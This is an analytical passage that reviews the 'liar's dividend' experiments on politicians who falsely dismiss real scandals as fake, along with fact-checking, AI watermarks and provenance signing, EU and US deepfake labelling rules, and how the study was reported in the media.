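In Study 2, some respondents read about the scandal, the politician's informational uncertainty statement, and then a fact-check attributed to a non-partisan organisation. The fact-check noted that the politician disputed the story, and reported evidence that the politician "did make the comments as originally reported". The authors modelled its language on that of the American fact-checkers FactCheck.org and PolitiFact. They kept it plain and left out graphics because a review of earlier research found that complex statements and visual elements make fact-checks less effective.

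*Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* gives the estimates and their standard errors, which measure how much each estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. The last column shows the range of effects compatible with each result, calculated from the standard errors.

| What people read after the scandal | Support compared with no response | Standard error | Compatible range |
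|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | +0.077 SD | 0.045 | −0.01 to +0.17 SD |
| The claim, then the fact-check | −0.012 SD | 0.045 | −0.10 to +0.08 SD |

The authors conclude from these figures that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's dividend. But Study 2 found only weak evidence of a dividend. The gain from the claim alone has a p-value of about 0.09, which the authors call borderline. The range for the fact-checked group also reaches 0.08 SD, so the fact-check may have left a gain as large as the one measured without it.

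The published table compares each treatment group with the control group but doesn't compare the two treatment groups, which differ by 0.089 SD. If all three groups were about the same size, the p-value for that difference is very close to 0.05, which doesn't settle whether the difference is real.

The other studies make the result more convincing. Informational uncertainty raised support by 0.17 SD on average after written reports, and a gain of that size is well outside the range for people who saw the fact-check. But both estimates in the table depend on the same control group. If that group was unusually friendly to the politicians, both estimates would be too low and the fact-check would look more effective than it was. The researchers did not repeat the test in a later study, and never tried a fact-check against oppositional rallying or after a video.

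The conditions also favoured the fact-check. Everyone in the group saw it immediately after the lie, and the politician never answered it. The politicians were no longer prominent, so respondents had little to lose by accepting that one of them had lied. In a real dispute, the politician can reply, and the authors warn that politicians may drown out fact-checkers. Voters also have to see the correction. Fewer than 2% of respondents in Study 2 clicked on the links about spotting fake news and deepfakes at the end of the survey. The authors interpret this as low interest, although people who have just finished a paid survey have little reason to stay.

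Other research on fact-checks is encouraging but addresses a different problem. In Dan's experiment, a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced, and in some cases removed, the damage that fake scandal videos did to a politician's reputation. Those fact-checks cleared an innocent politician, whereas fact-checking a false denial means persuading people that a guilty one is lying. Liars can also fake fact-checks. In the Dutch experiment by Hameleers and Marquart, fabricated fact-checks made people doubt a genuine video.

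### What the authors recommend

In their May 2024 commentary for Brookings, Schiff and colleagues made four proposals for a year of major elections around the world. In their earlier journal article, they also suggested that people exposing a politician's misconduct should use video where they can.

| Recommendation | Evidence from the five studies |
|---|---|
| Fact-check politicians' denials as well as the original stories | One comparison in Study 2 |
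| Label or watermark AI-generated content | None |
| Teach media, digital and AI literacy | No test of teaching; some results on people's existing literacy |
| Track political deepfakes | None |
| Use video evidence to expose misconduct | Studies 1 and 4, run before AI video became common |

The results on literacy give the third proposal little support. In Study 1, false claims appeared to work slightly better on people with more media literacy than on people with less, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In Study 2, the authors asked people who had read the false claim whether it had increased their support for the politician. Those who said it had were more worried about fake news than the others and more confident that they could detect it. The authors suggest that this confidence may be a sign of gullibility. But this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments,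 because people are poor judges of what influenced them.

In one exploratory result, however, oppositional rallying worked better on out-partisans who were less familiar with deepfakes, the opposite of what Chesney and Citron's forecast implies. None of these comparisons shows what a course in media literacy would do, because people who already know more about the media differ from others in many ways. In the commentary, the authors acknowledge that raising awareness of deepfakes can increase uncertainty and distrust. A lesson that only teaches people to be suspicious could therefore help the liar, so it would be more useful to teach them how to confirm that a recording is real. The authors advise readers to look for confirmation from several competing sources.

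For tracking, the authors point to the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which their lab at Purdue created. It records whom political deepfakes target, how they spread and what strategies they serve. The authors expect journalists to look up individual incidents, researchers to study trends, and legislators to use the data when writing laws, such as a bill then pending in Indiana against "fabricated media" close to an election. A count of real recordings that politicians falsely dismissed would bear more directly on the liar's dividend, but the database, as the commentary describes it, collects deepfakes.

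### Why a missing label proves little

A watermark is a signal that an AI tool hides in the content it produces, and specialised software can detect it. Finding one is strong evidence that the content is AI-generated. In October 2026, a video of a police officer freeing a trapped bear cub circulated on X. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checking tool found a watermark called SynthID in it, which showed that the video came from OpenAI's tools.

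Failing to find a watermark is much weaker evidence, because some tools don't add one and people can remove or damage those that exist. Suppose a viewer thinks that 30 of every 100 clips she sees are fake, and that half of the fakes carry a watermark that a checker can find. The checker will flag 15 clips and pass 85, of which 15 are fake, so she should still think an unmarked clip has about an 18% chance of being fake. If 95% of fakes carried a detectable watermark, that chance would fall to about 2%. Labelling could weaken a false denial, but only if it covered nearly all fakes and voters knew that it did. A politician could still say that the forger used a tool that doesn't add watermarks.

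Schiff and colleagues also say that people must notice and understand the labels and trust the companies that apply them, and that the watermarks must resist tampering. In 2024 they wrote that this last goal "remains elusive".

Software that estimates from the image itself whether a video is AI-generated can make matters worse. Βλαχάκης (2026), in *«Είναι AI»*, an article for the Greek site Techblog, describes a genuine video that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted in 2026 to refute rumours of his death. One detection tool rated it "96.9% AI", while others gave conflicting results. Anyone who wants to deny a real recording can quote a mistaken but official-looking number like that.

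Provenance records fit the problem better because they identify genuine recordings. A camera or phone signs the file with a secret cryptographic key when it makes a recording, and anyone can later check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the file, the signature no longer matches. A politician who calls a signed recording a deepfake has to explain how the forger obtained a valid signature. The record can't show whether someone staged the scene or whether the clip leaves out something important.

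Signing also puts people with unsigned recordings at a disadvantage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that once most authentic recordings carry signatures, a missing signature becomes a reason for suspicion. The liar's dividend then falls to zero for signed recordings and rises for the rest. That puts pressure on newsrooms and phone makers to adopt signing, but it also makes it easier to dismiss an old tape or a bystander's clip from a cheap phone. The fall to zero assumes that viewers check signatures and trust them, which no liar's dividend experiment has tested.

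### Labelling law in the European Union and the United States

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now requires labels on AI-generated content. Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) reported that the requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus had entered into force on 27 July. According to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it delayed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems but kept the August date for the transparency rules in Article 50. The European Commission has published guidelines on these rules, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content.

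Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. It also requires people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The amendment extended the marking deadline to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this period has now ended. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

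Under these rules, a politician caught on a real recording can still easily call it fake. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that nobody has to label material generated before that date. A politician can explain the missing label by saying that the supposed fake is older than the rules or that its maker ignored them. The labelling duties also apply only to synthetic material, so they do not help a journalist prove that a recording is genuine.

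The United States has no comparable federal law. Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, describes federal legislation as "essentially nonexistent", though many states require campaigns to disclose deepfakes in potentially deceptive advertisements. These state rules help voters recognise fakes but have the same gap as the European rules.

### From a survey to an election

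Even against written reports, where the lie worked, the gain of about 0.2 SD is not a reliable forecast for a campaign. The studies used retired politicians and covered only offensive remarks, which Schiff and colleagues acknowledge some people would call minor gaffes. They do not show whether the lie helps more in a serious scandal. It might, because the politician has more support to lose. But a bribery case often involves bank records and witnesses as well as a recording, and calling the recording fake does not explain those away.

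The timing was also artificial, because respondents saw the denial within moments of the scandal. The authors call this a "best-case scenario" for the politician because the two messages can cancel out immediately. In practice a denial may come days later, when people have already formed an opinion. Some research suggests that people keep their feeling about a politician even after they forget the details, in which case a late denial would help less. If the first impression fades instead, the most recent message may have the most influence, and a late denial would help more.

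Each respondent also saw only one denial of each scandal, and only the fact-checking group saw it contradicted. In a campaign, replies from opponents, further reporting and new evidence could shrink the effect. Repetition and friendly media could enlarge it for a sitting leader, and the authors describe their estimates as deliberately conservative.

The experiments also left out audio-only recordings, which politicians such as Mubarak Ardol have faced as leaks. The results for text and video are therefore not a firm guide to what happens when a politician denies a voice recording.

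The experiments may overstate or understate the effect, so they are better evidence that politicians have an incentive to lie than of how many votes they gain by lying. This evidence justifies checking denials as carefully as accusations, which is inexpensive and useful even if the effect in real campaigns is small. The study alone would not justify a costly labelling system, which has to be justified by the other harms that deepfakes cause.

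### What readers took from it

In October 2024, the American Political Science Association published *Cry “Fake News” and Gain Support* (de Kleer, 2024), a digest of the article. The digest keeps the exception for video and describes the lie as "at least as effective as traditional denials (if not more)". This is close to the article's wording, but a reader could easily miss that the experiment found no significant difference between the two. The digest also reports that fact-checking can eliminate the gain, but doesn't mention that the gain in that test was borderline.

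In the EGAP policy brief, Williamson is also careful about video and notes that the surveys predate the spread of generative AI. But he goes beyond the data when he calls the claim of misinformation "marginally more effective" than simple denial, since the difference could easily be chance. He also describes the strategy as "highly effective", which is generous for an effect of around 0.2 standard deviations.

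Kaylyn Schiff discussed the research on CNN with the presenter Michael Smerconish. Purdue University's *Research on the “Liar’s Dividend” Gains Attention*, which describes the interview, connects the finding to confusion over AI-generated content but unfortunately leaves out the exception for video. Without it, a reader would naturally assume that the lie works best against evidence that AI can now imitate. The page also reports that calling a scandal fake works better than "other types of responses" such as apologising or staying silent, but it does not mention simple denial.

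The researchers' summaries probably encouraged that second omission. In the article's abstract, they name silence and apology as the alternatives that the lie outperforms. In their Brookings commentary, they mention that some respondents saw a simple denial but never give the result. Yet that result bears directly on whether misinformation has made lying more useful to politicians than it used to be.

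Purdue University's list of publications that drew on the research also includes an expert brief from the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, and further work at Brookings. At the end of November 2026, Βλαχάκης cited the study as evidence that the excuse works, in an article mainly about real videos that people had dismissed as AI. The article's opening summary mentions the excuse's advantage over apologising but omits the exception for video.

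Some academic citations also stretch the finding. Mohamed cites the study, alongside other work, for the idea that people reject unwelcome but correct information by assuming it might be a deepfake. That may well happen, but the experiments tested how people respond after a politician calls a real scandal fake, not whether they become suspicious unprompted.

The most substantial published challenge concerns video. Grohmann and colleagues call the earlier evidence on audiovisual material "inconclusive" and ran their German experiment to clarify it. The journal's online archive has the original study's data and code, but no published reanalysis appears to have used them.

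### A president blames AI

In September 2025, a video spread online of someone throwing black bags out of an upper window of the White House. Officials told reporters that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance (Smith, 2025, *Trump says the video of garbage bags*). Hours later, a Fox News correspondent showed the clip to President Trump, who said it was "probably AI-generated" and argued that the building's armoured windows don't open. Price (2025), in *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI*, describes the staff's statement more cautiously, as "seeming to confirm" the video, but Smith cites multiple officials who said it was authentic.

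Trump then told reporters that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI". The Star's *Fake news?* (2025), a reprint of an Associated Press report, connects the episode to the liar's dividend and to Chesney and Citron's forecast. It quotes Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had long argued that once anything can be fake, "nothing has to be real".

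The closest condition in the experiments is a politician who uses informational uncertainty to dispute a video, which brought no significant gain in either study. The comparison is imperfect because Trump was in office, he gave a physical reason for doubting the clip, and his own staff had already explained it. The bags were also hardly a scandal, so he had little support to win back.
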